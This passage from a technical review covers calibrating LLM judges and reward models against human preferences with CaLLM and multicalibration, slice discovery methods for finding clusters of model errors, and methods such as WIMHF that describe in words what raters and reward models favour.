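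Some of this improvement probably has little to do with groups, because MCGrad also replaced a weak model with a stronger one. Its boosted trees can represent interactions between features, which someone would have to add to a logistic regression. On the credit and medical data, where the logistic regression was already close to calibrated, MCGrad lowered the error by only about 3–4%.

Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. Platt scaling is a standard method that fits one logistic curve to all of a model's predictions. On another 120 models, MCGrad lowered the logistic loss for 88.7%. The median reduction was only 1.4% for logistic loss but 54% for expected calibration error. Calibration error rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth of models. Tax and colleagues inspected some of the models that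 got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. They had not yet tried MCGrad on text embeddings.

### From tables to pairs of responses

CaLLM starts from a judge's stated confidence that the first response is better. In the main experiments, the judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The same model converted each response into an embedding. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and uses principal component analysis to keep the 4 to 32 directions in which the differences vary most. It then appends the judge's confidence, so MCGrad receives at most 33 numbers for each comparison.

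Subtracting the embeddings removes much of what the two responses share and keeps their differences, such as in length or tone. This helps find biases that depend on how the responses compare, but it probably makes groups that depend only on the prompt harder to find, because two answers to the same medical question share most of their medical content.

### A bound on the bias of an unnamed group

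The groups that matter to a developer are defined on the text, while MCGrad works only with the numbers in the representation. The main theorem in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* relates the two. It measures the bias on a group g in a band B by the size of the average residual among the group's members there. To bound this, it picks a stand-in h, which is a function of the representation, such as a tree, that roughly tracks membership of the group. After correction,

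bias ≤ [ατ + P(B) · (λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and B)

Here P(B) is the share of comparisons in the band and P(g and B) is the share that are in both the group and the band. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ατ | the violation that the correction may leave on the stand-in |
| λ | the part of the judge's error that the representation can't predict |
| φ | the part of group membership that the representation can't predict |
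| ψ | the gap between the stand-in and the predictable part of membership |
| χ | a limit on the predictable error that the correction has left behind |

The second and third sources of bias are products, so each is small if either of its factors is small. Suppose a judge overrates answers from its own model family because of their style. If the representation doesn't reveal which model wrote an answer, φ is large. But if it records the style that causes the error, λ is small and CaLLM can still remove the bias. CaLLM can also remove the bias if the representation identifies the group exactly, because φ is then zero and any error in λ must come from differences among comparisons that average out within the group.

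The denominator weakens the bound for rare groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data and spreads evenly over ten bands, P(g and B) is 0.001. To guarantee a bias below 10 points, the whole numerator must be less than 0.0001.

### A group that the representation can't reveal

The term λφ can't be removed from the bound. The proof constructs a group whose bias equals λφ divided by the group's share of the data, even though the predictions pass every available test. Here is the construction with 1,000 comparisons and a group containing 10% of them.

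| Comparisons | Number | Wins for the first response | Share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 100 | 80 | 80% | 50% |
| Outside the group | 900 | 420 | 46.7% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50% |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated overall but 30 points too low in the group. The representation is the same for every comparison, so an auditor that relies on it has 1,000 identical inputs, half of which are wins. It cannot separate the group from the rest, and more labels would only confirm the 50% win rate.

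The errors are +0.3 for a tenth of the comparisons and −0.033 for the rest, so their root mean square, λ, is 0.1. The corresponding figure for group membership, φ, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.3. Dividing their product, 0.03, by the group's share of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.3, which equals the bias.

Correcting predictions helps little if the representation encodes the group only weakly. Suppose the representation includes a feature that is present in 200 comparisons, 60 of them from the group. The first response wins 56.7% of these 200 and 48.3% of the other 800. After a perfect correction on this feature, the average prediction for the group is 53.3%, which is still almost 27 points too low. Most of the group has the feature, but so do 140 other comparisons, which dilute the correction.

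If somebody names the group, the developer can add membership in it as a feature. Then φ and ψ are both zero, and only the tolerance ατ remains in the numerator.

### Results on five sets of comparisons

The experiments used the five data sets described earlier. CaLLM learned its correction on four fifths of each data set and was tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation. All comparisons with the same prompt stayed in the same fifth.

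The experiments measured error on three known biases. Verbosity groups record whether the first response is shorter than, longer than or the same length as the second. Family groups record which responses, if any, come from the judge's own model family. Every comparison has a first response, so the position groups are defined using the names of the models that wrote the responses. They record whether the response whose model name comes first alphabetically appeared first or second.

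CaLLM received none of these groups. The methods compared with it included two that query the judge with the responses in both orders, one that interleaves the two responses in a single prompt, and one that predicts what the judge would say if both responses were equally long. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of data set and bias, and the other three were on the two smallest data sets.

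Platt scaling is a fairer comparison because, unlike those competitors, it learns from human labels. The table gives the median reduction in error relative to the uncorrected judge. The Platt column comes from the detailed results in the appendix.

| Bias | Best of the bias-specific methods | Platt scaling | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 36% | 57% | 64% |
| Verbosity | 22% | 21% | 60% |
| Family | 31% | 37% | 46% |

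Much of the improvement on position and family therefore comes from ordinary calibration. The judge was overconfident on all kinds of comparison, and correcting that lowers the measured error on almost any group. But the search for groups made a large difference on verbosity, because ordinary calibration adjusts all predictions of the same confidence in the same way, so it can't lower them for long responses and raise them for short ones.

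After correction, 12 of the 14 combinations showed no strong evidence of miscalibration. This standard is lenient, because evidence counts as strong only if perfect calibration would produce it less than once in 100,000 trials. Five of the 14 combinations met the standard before correction, including all three on MT-Bench, which is too small to provide strong evidence of any but very large errors. CaLLM's two failures were on verbosity in PKU and the Arena conversations, the two largest data sets, where small errors are easiest to detect.

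Average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points. It rose from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench, but only from 79% to 81% on MT-Bench. A second theorem in the paper gives conditions under which accuracy should rise. The correction can change accuracy only where it reverses the judge's verdict. Suppose it reverses 10% of verdicts and gives the newly favoured response an average probability of 0.65. If those probabilities are right, the new verdicts are correct 65% of the time and the old ones were correct 35% of the time, so overall accuracy rises by 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percentage points. The theorem subtracts from this gain an allowance for any remaining miscalibration.

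The accuracy gain doesn't show that all the judge's errors were biases in the usual sense. Boosted trees trained on embeddings and human choices form a small preference model, so they can learn what the raters in a particular data set like and add this to the judge's verdict. Keeping each prompt in one part of the data prevents the trees from memorising prompts, but they can still learn habits that run through the whole data set.

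In a further test with a smaller judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 combinations. Another test kept the original judge but took the embeddings from a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, as a developer would need to do if the judge were available only through an API. Position and family errors barely changed on most data sets, but verbosity errors rose on all five, perhaps because the judge's own internal state records length more directly.

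### What naming a group adds

Adding the three kinds of group to the features lowered the error further. The effect was largest for verbosity.

| Data set | Judge alone | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Arena conversations | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| PPE | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| RewardBench | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

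When the groups were named, none of the 14 combinations showed strong evidence of miscalibration. So a developer who already suspects a bias should include it as a feature, even if the method doesn't require that.

An appendix to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tests how well trees can predict membership of each group from the representation. Median accuracy was 98% for family, 92% for verbosity and 76% for position. Naming the family groups added little, as expected, since the representation already identifies them. For verbosity, the 8% error in predicting membership still mattered because the judge's error on those groups was so large.

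For position on PKU, trees predicted the groups no better than a coin flip, yet CaLLM cut the error from 12.3% to 2.8%, close to the 2.6% reached by naming the groups. The paper treats this as an example of the theorem, in which the representation captures the error but not the group. A simpler explanation is possible. Each PKU pair comes from a single model, so sorting the responses by model name may split them almost at random. The error on a random split is just the judge's overall miscalibration, and Platt scaling alone reduced the error to 5.3%.

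### Groups chosen at random

Position, verbosity and family were already known biases, so testing on them can't show whether CaLLM corrects unknown ones. To test this, the researchers divided the embeddings of the prompt and both responses into 1,000 groups, without using the labels or the judge's predictions. CaLLM lowered the worst error on these groups by a median of 52%, compared with 25% for the best competitor. Its lead was clear on four data sets but negligible on MT-Bench.

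This is the most relevant test for finding hidden failures, but it has two weaknesses. First, the uncorrected judge's error on the random groups matched its position error to two decimal places on both PKU and the Arena conversations, probably because the worst violation in both cases was in the data set as a whole. If so, part of the 52% again comes from ordinary calibration. The paper doesn't report how Platt scaling performs on the random groups. Second, arbitrary regions of an embedding space may not resemble the narrow, coherent failures a developer worries about. Planting known failures, as described earlier, would test this more directly.

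The researchers also tested every overlap of the three known biases, such as longer responses that come from the judge's own model family and appear first. CaLLM had the lowest error on all five data sets. On RewardBench, a method that queries the judge in both orders had a lower error than CaLLM on position alone, 6.1% against 6.9%. When the test included the other biases and the overlaps, that method's error was 11.7%, against 7.3% for CaLLM.

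### Confidence scores for language models

Researchers first used multicalibration on language models to estimate whether an answer was correct. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, faced the same problem as CaLLM, that text doesn't come with a list of features. They formed groups by clustering the prompts' embeddings and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The second method produces groups with a plain description.

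Detommaso and colleagues also dealt with overfitting. If a group has 200 answers with confidence spread evenly over ten bands, each band has only 20, which is too few to estimate an error rate well. They instead corrected all answers in the group with confidence below some threshold, or above it. The set below 0.8, for example, contains 160 of the 200. They prove that perfect multicalibration means the same thing whether it is defined with bands or thresholds, provided the true success rate changes smoothly with confidence.

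Clustering works poorly for biases in judges. The CaLLM experiments included two correction algorithms that used clusters as their groups, one of them a variant of the algorithm of Detommaso and colleagues. On verbosity in PKU, they left errors of 17.7% and 16.9%, compared with 5.6% for CaLLM. Clusters tend to group texts by subject, so they mix comparisons in which the longer response comes first with comparisons in which it comes second.

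In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) looked for groups in a model's reasoning. They had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about the written reasoning behind each answer, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. They predicted whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered correctly on four question-answering benchmarks.

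One example shows why grouping answers by topic is not enough. Among answers on computer security with a confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor looked calibrated. But answers whose reasoning had considered several plausible options were right only 50.0% of the time, while the other 53 were right 90.6% of the time. The sample is small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, and it fits the results on the full benchmarks, where adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the squared error by between 4.5% and 15.0%.

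Correcting on the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm had no information about topics. It gave a lower squared error than correcting on topics alone on three benchmarks, but a higher one on PopQA (0.125 versus 0.114). Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the squared error only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss, but that revealing such errors doesn't guarantee an improvement. A developer therefore has to measure whether a new set of groups helps.

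Their method should carry over to LLM judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict, but it wouldn't work on a reward model that outputs only a number. It finds only the patterns that its questions cover, whereas CaLLM can use anything in the embedding. But every group it corrects has a description, because a person wrote the question that defines it.

### When the correction is worth making

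The broadest evidence on whether such corrections help comes from *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, which ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. Models that were already well calibrated gained little, including simple neural networks on tabular data. The algorithms helped most on large image and language data sets, but they were very sensitive to their settings, and developers often had to try many combinations to avoid overfitting. Platt scaling and similar methods, which have few or no settings, sometimes did nearly as well with a fraction of the computation.

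Tax and colleagues dispute part of this, since MCGrad clearly beat such simple methods in their tests without reducing accuracy. Differences between the two studies explain most of the disagreement. The 2024 study used older algorithms and checked 10 to 20 named groups per data set, while MCGrad's largest gains were on groups that nobody had named. Tax and colleagues also started from logistic regressions, which leave more to correct than neural networks do. The CaLLM results fit both accounts, since Platt scaling made most of the correction for position but very little of it for verbosity.

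The 2024 study also explains why a correction needs labels that the model wasn't trained on. A neural network usually fits its training data so closely that little error remains on it, even for groups where the network does badly on new data. A developer who runs the correction on the comparisons used to train the reward model may therefore find nothing to fix. Holding back comparisons for the correction leaves fewer for training, and the best split depends on the data set.

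### Applying the method to a reward model

CaLLM tests two LLM judges that state their confidence in words, but no reward model trained to output scores. A reward model can supply the only two things the method needs, a predicted preference and a representation. The gains may be smaller, though, because a Bradley-Terry model is trained to minimise the logistic loss on human choices, and so may start out better calibrated than a judge that was never trained on them.

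Correcting a reward model also raises two problems that don't arise for a judge. First, the boosted trees can give inconsistent predictions when the responses swap places, unlike a model that scores each response separately. A corrected prediction of 0.7 in one order might become 0.4 in the other, instead of 0.3. Training on every comparison in both orders would reduce this problem, and averaging the two predictions would remove it. Second, the correction applies to pairs, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs a score for a single response. The corrected predictions may not correspond to any set of scores, and could even favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The corrected model would still be useful for evaluation, or for choosing between two responses.

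CaLLM also reveals little about what was wrong with the judge. It doesn't establish whether a feature such as length caused an error or merely accompanied it. Its correction is a sum of many trees over unnamed principal components, so a developer gets better predictions but no description of the groups that were corrected. The developer could sort comparisons by how much the correction changed their predictions and read the ones that changed most, as Kim and colleagues did with the photographs their auditor scored highest. But when the responses are long, it could still be hard to work out what those comparisons have in common, and the top of the list could mix several unrelated failures.

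## How slice discovery methods find clusters of errors

Slice discovery methods return a few groups of errors that a person can describe, which a correction such as CaLLM's does not provide. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers and have only recently tried them on language models. The methods take single labeled inputs, so a developer has to adapt them before using them on comparisons.

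### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, stated the problem formally. A method receives a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples, and returns several slicing functions, each of which picks out a subset of the data. Suppose the classifier does badly on certain coherent groups. The method succeeds if, for every such group S, at least one slicing function ψ satisfies

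P(example is in S | ψ picks it) > β

where β is a chosen threshold. With β = 0.8, more than 80% of the examples that ψ picks must belong to the group.

A slice must have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that people would recognise its members as a single kind of thing. A list of all the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100%, but it doesn't qualify if the mistakes have nothing else in common. Nor does a folder of dog photographs if the model classifies dogs as well as anything else. The error rate is easy to measure, but coherence depends on human judgement, so most methods use closeness in an embedding as a substitute for it.

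### Domino in three steps

Domino embeds each image as a vector, using a network such as CLIP. CLIP was trained on captioned images so that an image and a phrase that describes it get similar vectors.

**Slice.** Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several hidden slices. Each slice has a size, a bell-shaped cloud in the embedding space, a set of label frequencies and a set of prediction frequencies. An image's degree of membership in a slice is proportional to

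size × density at the image's embedding × (frequency of its label)^γ × (frequency of its prediction)^γ

The fitting procedure calculates every image's membership in every slice, then re-estimates each slice's size, cloud and frequencies from its members. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving.

The exponent γ sets how much errors count relative to content. Suppose a bird classifier wrongly predicts "bird" for a photograph of an empty sky, which could belong to either of two slices of equal size. Labels are equally frequent in both slices, but the classifier predicts "bird" for 80% of slice A and only 10% of slice B. The photograph's content is more typical of B, whose density at that point is 100 times as high. With γ = 1, the ratio from predictions is 8 to 1 for A and the ratio from content is 100 to 1 for B, so A gets only 7% of the membership. With γ = 3, the ratio from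 predictions is cubed to 512 to 1, and A gets 84%. A low γ therefore produces clusters of similar pictures with mixed results, while a high γ groups one type of error regardless of what the pictures show.

To describe a slice in words, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's members and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a slice of birds photographed at night, this removes most of what all birds share and leaves the darkness. Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrase.

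Domino assigns examples to clusters partly by their labels, so a cluster is not yet a group in the sense used for multicalibration, where membership depends only on the input. A description such as "empty skies" turns the cluster into a group that an auditor can look for in new data.

### Making coherence part of the objective

Domino encourages coherence only indirectly, through the shape of its clouds. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) measure and optimise coherence directly in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. They link each example to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The manifold compactness of a slice is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. The name refers to the idea that real data lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space. Links between close neighbours tend to follow that surface, whereas a straight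 line between distant points can cut across it.

Their method, MCSD, gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + λ Σ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share of the data, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find a second slice, the developer removes the first and runs the method again.

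The constant λ controls how much weight the method gives to similarity between examples. Suppose a slice can hold four examples. Four unrelated mistakes with a loss of 2 each score 8. Four milder mistakes with a loss of 1.5 each, all near neighbours of one another, have 12 links and score 6 + 12λ, so the method selects them instead once λ exceeds 1/6. If λ is too high, it will select a tight cluster that contains few errors.

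MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it would work with a reward model's logistic loss. Yu and colleagues also tried it on text, with a classifier that detects toxic comments. The classifier recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall, 56.1% of those in the slice that Domino found, and only 25.2% of those in MCSD's slice. To describe MCSD's slice, the researchers asked ChatGPT how ten comments from it differed from ten other toxic comments. ChatGPT answered that the comments from the slice discussed ethics and history at length and defended marginalised groups. The researchers read the slice, agreed, and concluded that the classifier tends to miss toxicity in comments that are positive about minorities. Ten comments are weak evidence for ChatGPT's description, and confirming it would require testing the classifier on new comments that fit it.

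### Searching combinations of readable attributes

Another approach is to label the data with readable attributes and then search for slices. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) had a GPT model propose attributes of images, such as the amount of background clutter, and assign every image a value for each. A program then enumerated combinations of values and measured the classifier's accuracy on the images matching each combination.

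The search relies on the fact that adding a condition to a slice can never add members, though it can raise or lower the slice's accuracy. So if fewer than ten images are both white and blurry, the program can skip every longer combination that includes those two conditions. With this and related shortcuts, the search over combinations of four attributes ran about 510 times as fast as brute force.

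Every slice now has a description from the start, but there are too many slices to read. For a small classifier that distinguished five kinds of bear, HiBug2 returned 1,086 combinations of three attributes on which accuracy was at least 20 points below average. Many of these must overlap, and some probably arose by chance. A model that is right 78% of the time will get five or fewer images right in about 5% of ten-image slices, even when those slices are no harder than average.

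A group found by a search may not show a high error rate on fresh data. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, ran SliceLine, an earlier combination search, on a language model's answers to two public benchmarks. SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but none of the 48 properties that the researchers tested separately passed their checks. Their samples of 150 and 115 questions were too small to rule out real differences of 5 to 15 points.

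Attribute searches also require a list again, because they can find only failures that the attributes describe. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) raises this objection for reward models, whose weaknesses vary with their training and preference data. Its method gives up some readability to find failures at a larger scale.

### How often the methods recover a known slice

To test a method, researchers need models whose bad slices they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each combined a data set, a classifier and at least one slice on which the classifier did badly, for one of three reasons:

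- **Rare slices:** the training data contained few examples of a subclass, such as photographs taken at night.
- **Correlation slices:** the label usually occurred with some other feature, such as birds with sky, and the classifier could rely on that feature.
- **Noisy-label slices:** the labels were wrong more often in the slice than elsewhere.

Domino identified the true slice in 36% of cases, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

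A much simpler method, which only grouped examples by label and prediction without looking at their content, did better on correlation slices. This probably works because most false alarms from a classifier that relies on the sky to detect birds will be images of empty skies, so the false alarms are already close to the slice.

The scores also depended on the choice of embedding. For trained classifiers on natural images, CLIP embeddings gave scores nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own activations did. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it in its activations. An auditor of a reward model might therefore try both the model's activations and an outside embedding.

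Later work is less favourable. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained each model on wrong labels for one to three slices of the data, so that it would fail on them. They counted only clusters in which at least 80% of the members belonged to a given slice, and considered the slice found if those clusters together covered at least 80% of it. For photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

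The table lists their results alongside those of Yu and colleagues, who measured precision-at-10 on part of Domino's benchmark. Precision-at-10 is the share of a cluster's ten highest-ranked members that belong to the true slice. Spotlight searches for a dense region of high loss, and Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot clusters a two-dimensional map of the data.

| Method | Planted slices found, synthetic images | Planted slices found, photographs | Precision-at-10, rare slices |
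|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 52.5% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 28.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 18.1% |
| MCSD | not tested | not tested | 61.1% |

PlaneSpot ranks first in one study and last in the other. Each study introduced a new method and found that it did best, so a developer can't assume that the best method on a published benchmark will also be best on preference data. The factors that made slices hard to find were more consistent. All the methods that Plumb and colleagues tested did worse when a model had several bad slices, often because they merged two slices into one cluster, and most did worse on narrower slices. These difficulties matter for reward models, which probably have many narrow failures at once.

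Precision-at-10 can also overstate how well a method works, because it ignores everything ranked below the top ten. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) retested Domino on four image data sets with known slices. Its precision-at-10 ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, but only 2% to 58% of the members of the matching clusters belonged to the true slice. Domino's descriptive phrases could also mislead; for one slice of women's faces, they included "man".

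Konforti and colleagues got much purer clusters (66% to 95%) by using a classifier that first predicts readable concepts, such as hair colour, and then computes its answer from them. Researchers can then trace each error to particular concepts. This method requires concept labels and a model with a layer that predicts concepts. A reward model that outputs a single number doesn't have such a layer.

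### What people conclude from a slice

Even a pure cluster is of little use if people misread it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how 15 computer science students interpreted slices for a model that recognised objects in photographs. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot and, for comparison, random samples of the model's errors. For each slice of 20 images, the students described a group on which they thought the model did badly.

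The researchers then collected images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

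Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of a slice's 20 images matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. This is probably because the methods favour errors, so they can fill a slice with the few mistakes the model makes on a group it usually gets right.

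The students also disagreed with each other. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. A developer who asks one person to describe a slice therefore gets one of several plausible descriptions, and needs to test it.

### Failure patterns in language models

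Early work on text followed the same approach. *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022) explains clusters of errors by the linguistic features that are unusually common in them. *CASPER* (2026) notes that this method works only with classification data and encoder-only models, which read text but don't generate it.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds a human annotator to the search. The method trains a small classifier to recognise a slice from a few examples whose membership is known. The annotator then labels whether the example with the least certain prediction belongs to the slice, and the method retrains the classifier with that label and repeats.

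The method was tested on a public collection of toxic and non-toxic comments, using slices that people had already defined. The comments were represented either by the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, or by the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. On several slices, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the labels that mark whether a comment belongs to the slice.

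Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, were harder. For disagreement, a neural network using the activations reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels using the autoencoder's features, and 81.0% with 3,500 using the activations. These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is, since always answering "no" would be 80% accurate if the slice contained 20% of the comments. The method also needs an annotator who can already recognise the slice, so it is better suited to mapping a suspected failure than to finding a new one.

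Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked whether automatic methods could recover failure patterns without such help in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They used questions that people had sorted by school subject or mathematical skill. A category counted as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. On 4,900 mathematics problems, GPT-4o had one such pattern, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6%.

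The researchers then hid the categories and compared four methods. One gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Another asked for differences between the wrong and right answers. The other two clustered embeddings and had a language model describe the clusters. A separate language model rated the best match for each known pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's.

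Direct prompting did best in most cases. It averaged 3.6 across seven combinations of model and data set, compared with 2.9 for IntegrAI, a clustering method from earlier work. The researchers found that descriptions rated 4 were usually detailed enough to use, while those rated 3 often left out something important. The other clustering method's scores ranged from 1.7 to 4.5.

The test favours prompting in two ways. It doesn't penalise false patterns, so a method that lists many guesses can still score well. And the hidden categories were topics, which a language model can easily name after reading the questions. A reward model's preference for padded answers would be harder to spot, because it only shows when two responses are compared.

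### From single inputs to comparisons

Swapping the two responses in a comparison reverses the difference between their embeddings, the label, and the prediction, so a slice discovery method can split one type of failure into two clusters.

Suppose a reward model wrongly prefers the padded response to the concise one in 400 comparisons, and the padded response comes first in half of them. For each comparison, we subtract the second response's embedding from the first's. Let v be the typical difference when the padded response comes first.

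| Padded response | Number | Difference in embeddings | Model prefers | Raters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | +v | First | Second |
| Second | 200 | −v | Second | First |

The two halves lie on opposite sides of the space and have opposite labels and predictions. Domino would put them in separate clusters, and MCSD would find few or no links between them. Each cluster is half the size of the real slice and therefore harder to find.

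The auditor can avoid this by always putting the response that the reward model prefers first. All 400 errors then have a difference of about +v, and the label records whether the model was right. Cases where the model wrongly rejects a padded response have a difference near −v, which correctly separates them as a different failure. As before, the order must not depend on the raters' choice.

The difference between two responses' embeddings is a natural way to represent the pair when studying a reward model. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses a reward that is a weighted sum of the numbers in a response's embedding, so the gap between two scores depends only on the difference between the two embeddings. But subtraction hides the topic, as it does in CaLLM, so the auditor needs to add an embedding of the prompt to find failures that occur only on, say, medical questions.

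The prompt can then dominate the clusters. Suppose two topics are 1.0 apart in the prompt embedding, and padding shifts the difference vector by 0.2. Clustering methods usually work with squared distances, which are 1.0 and 0.04, so topic counts 25 times as much as padding. In the CaLLM experiments, correction methods based on clusters left most of the length bias in place, probably for this reason. Giving the difference vector more weight would help, but the right weight depends on the failure, which the auditor doesn't know yet.

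The description of a slice also needs to cover how the two responses differ. The auditor needs to know that the model prefers the longer of two answers, not just that the slice contains long answers. Domino's phrases describe one item at a time, whereas methods built for preference data can describe the difference between two responses.

### Readable groups without a guarantee

Most slice discovery methods look for groups of inputs on which a model has low accuracy, while a multicalibration auditor looks for groups on which the model's predictions are too high or too low.

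| Group | Average predicted preference | Share of wins | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical answers | 0.52 | 52% | 0 |
| Simple factual questions | 0.95 | 80% | −0.15 |

A slice discovery method would flag the nearly identical answers, where accuracy is only 52% but the model is rightly unsure, and ignore the factual questions, where accuracy is above average but the model is far too confident. An auditor would instead flag the factual questions and ignore the nearly identical answers. A developer can bring the method's choices closer to the auditor's by giving MCSD the residuals instead of the losses, with the sign chosen to look for overconfidence.

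Domino's benchmark included Kim and colleagues' multiaccuracy method, run on the same embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, Domino's mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64. The next-best method, which was not multiaccuracy, reached about half that. A direction in embedding space that predicts errors can span several slices, so it isolates any one of them poorly.

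Slice discovery also has no equivalent of multicalibration's guarantee over a whole class of groups. Domino returns a preset number of clusters, regardless of how many bad slices the model has, if any. Its fitting procedure can settle on a poor solution, and the output doesn't show which slices it merged or missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. In the photograph tests, even the best method missed about half of the planted slices.

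A developer can use an auditor to judge whether the list of slices is complete. The developer first turns each confirmed slice into a yes-or-no feature and corrects the model's predictions on those slices. The auditor then tries again to predict the residuals, this time on fresh comparisons. If it succeeds, the model has errors that the named slices don't explain, and the developer can rerun slice discovery on the comparisons where the predicted residuals are largest.

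## Describing in words what preference data and reward models favour

Several recent methods automatically describe in words how the two responses in a comparison differ, as in "one refuses and the other complies". Some describe what raters favour and others what a reward model favours. Identifying an error requires comparing the two, because a reward model goes wrong only where its preferences differ from the raters'.

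### From response pairs to described features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, introduce WIMHF, a method for finding out what raters favour without a list of features to test. It has four steps:

1. **Find features.** Turn each response into a text embedding of 1,536 numbers, subtract the second response's embedding from the first's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences.
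2. **Describe them.** For each feature, show a language model five comparisons in which the feature is especially strong, and ask what distinguishes the two responses. Repeat with other examples to get five candidate descriptions.
3. **Check the descriptions.** Give each description to a second language model with 300 new comparisons, and ask which response fits it better. The correlation between these answers and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if its correlation is not statistically significant.
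4. **Predict the labels.** Fit a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choices from the feature and the difference in word count.

The sparse autoencoder approximates each difference d as

d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Each v is a direction learned from the data set, and each z is the value of one feature. On average only four of the 32 values are non-zero, so a few features account for each difference. A value is positive when the first response shows more of the feature and negative when the second does. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values. Movva and colleagues found that an autoencoder with that restriction learned the same concept twice, once for each response position, much as slice discovery can split one failure into two clusters.

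The fidelity check is lenient. With 300 comparisons and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average over all features was 0.33, so the descriptions are rough labels. Sparse features were still much easier to describe than the alternatives. On average, 19.6 of 32 passed, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components of the same differences. CaLLM's trees take principal components as input, so using sparse features instead might make its corrections easier to explain.

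### What raters favour in seven data sets

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven data sets: votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF), Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, Community Alignment, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. WIMHF would therefore probably miss a preference for polished answers that are wrong.

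One measure of how much the features capture is the chance that a regression on them ranks a random win above a random loss. Guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features gave 0.672 on average, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B gave 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement from a regression on the full embeddings. The share of the reward model's improvement ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so a short list of features explains some raters' choices much better than others'.

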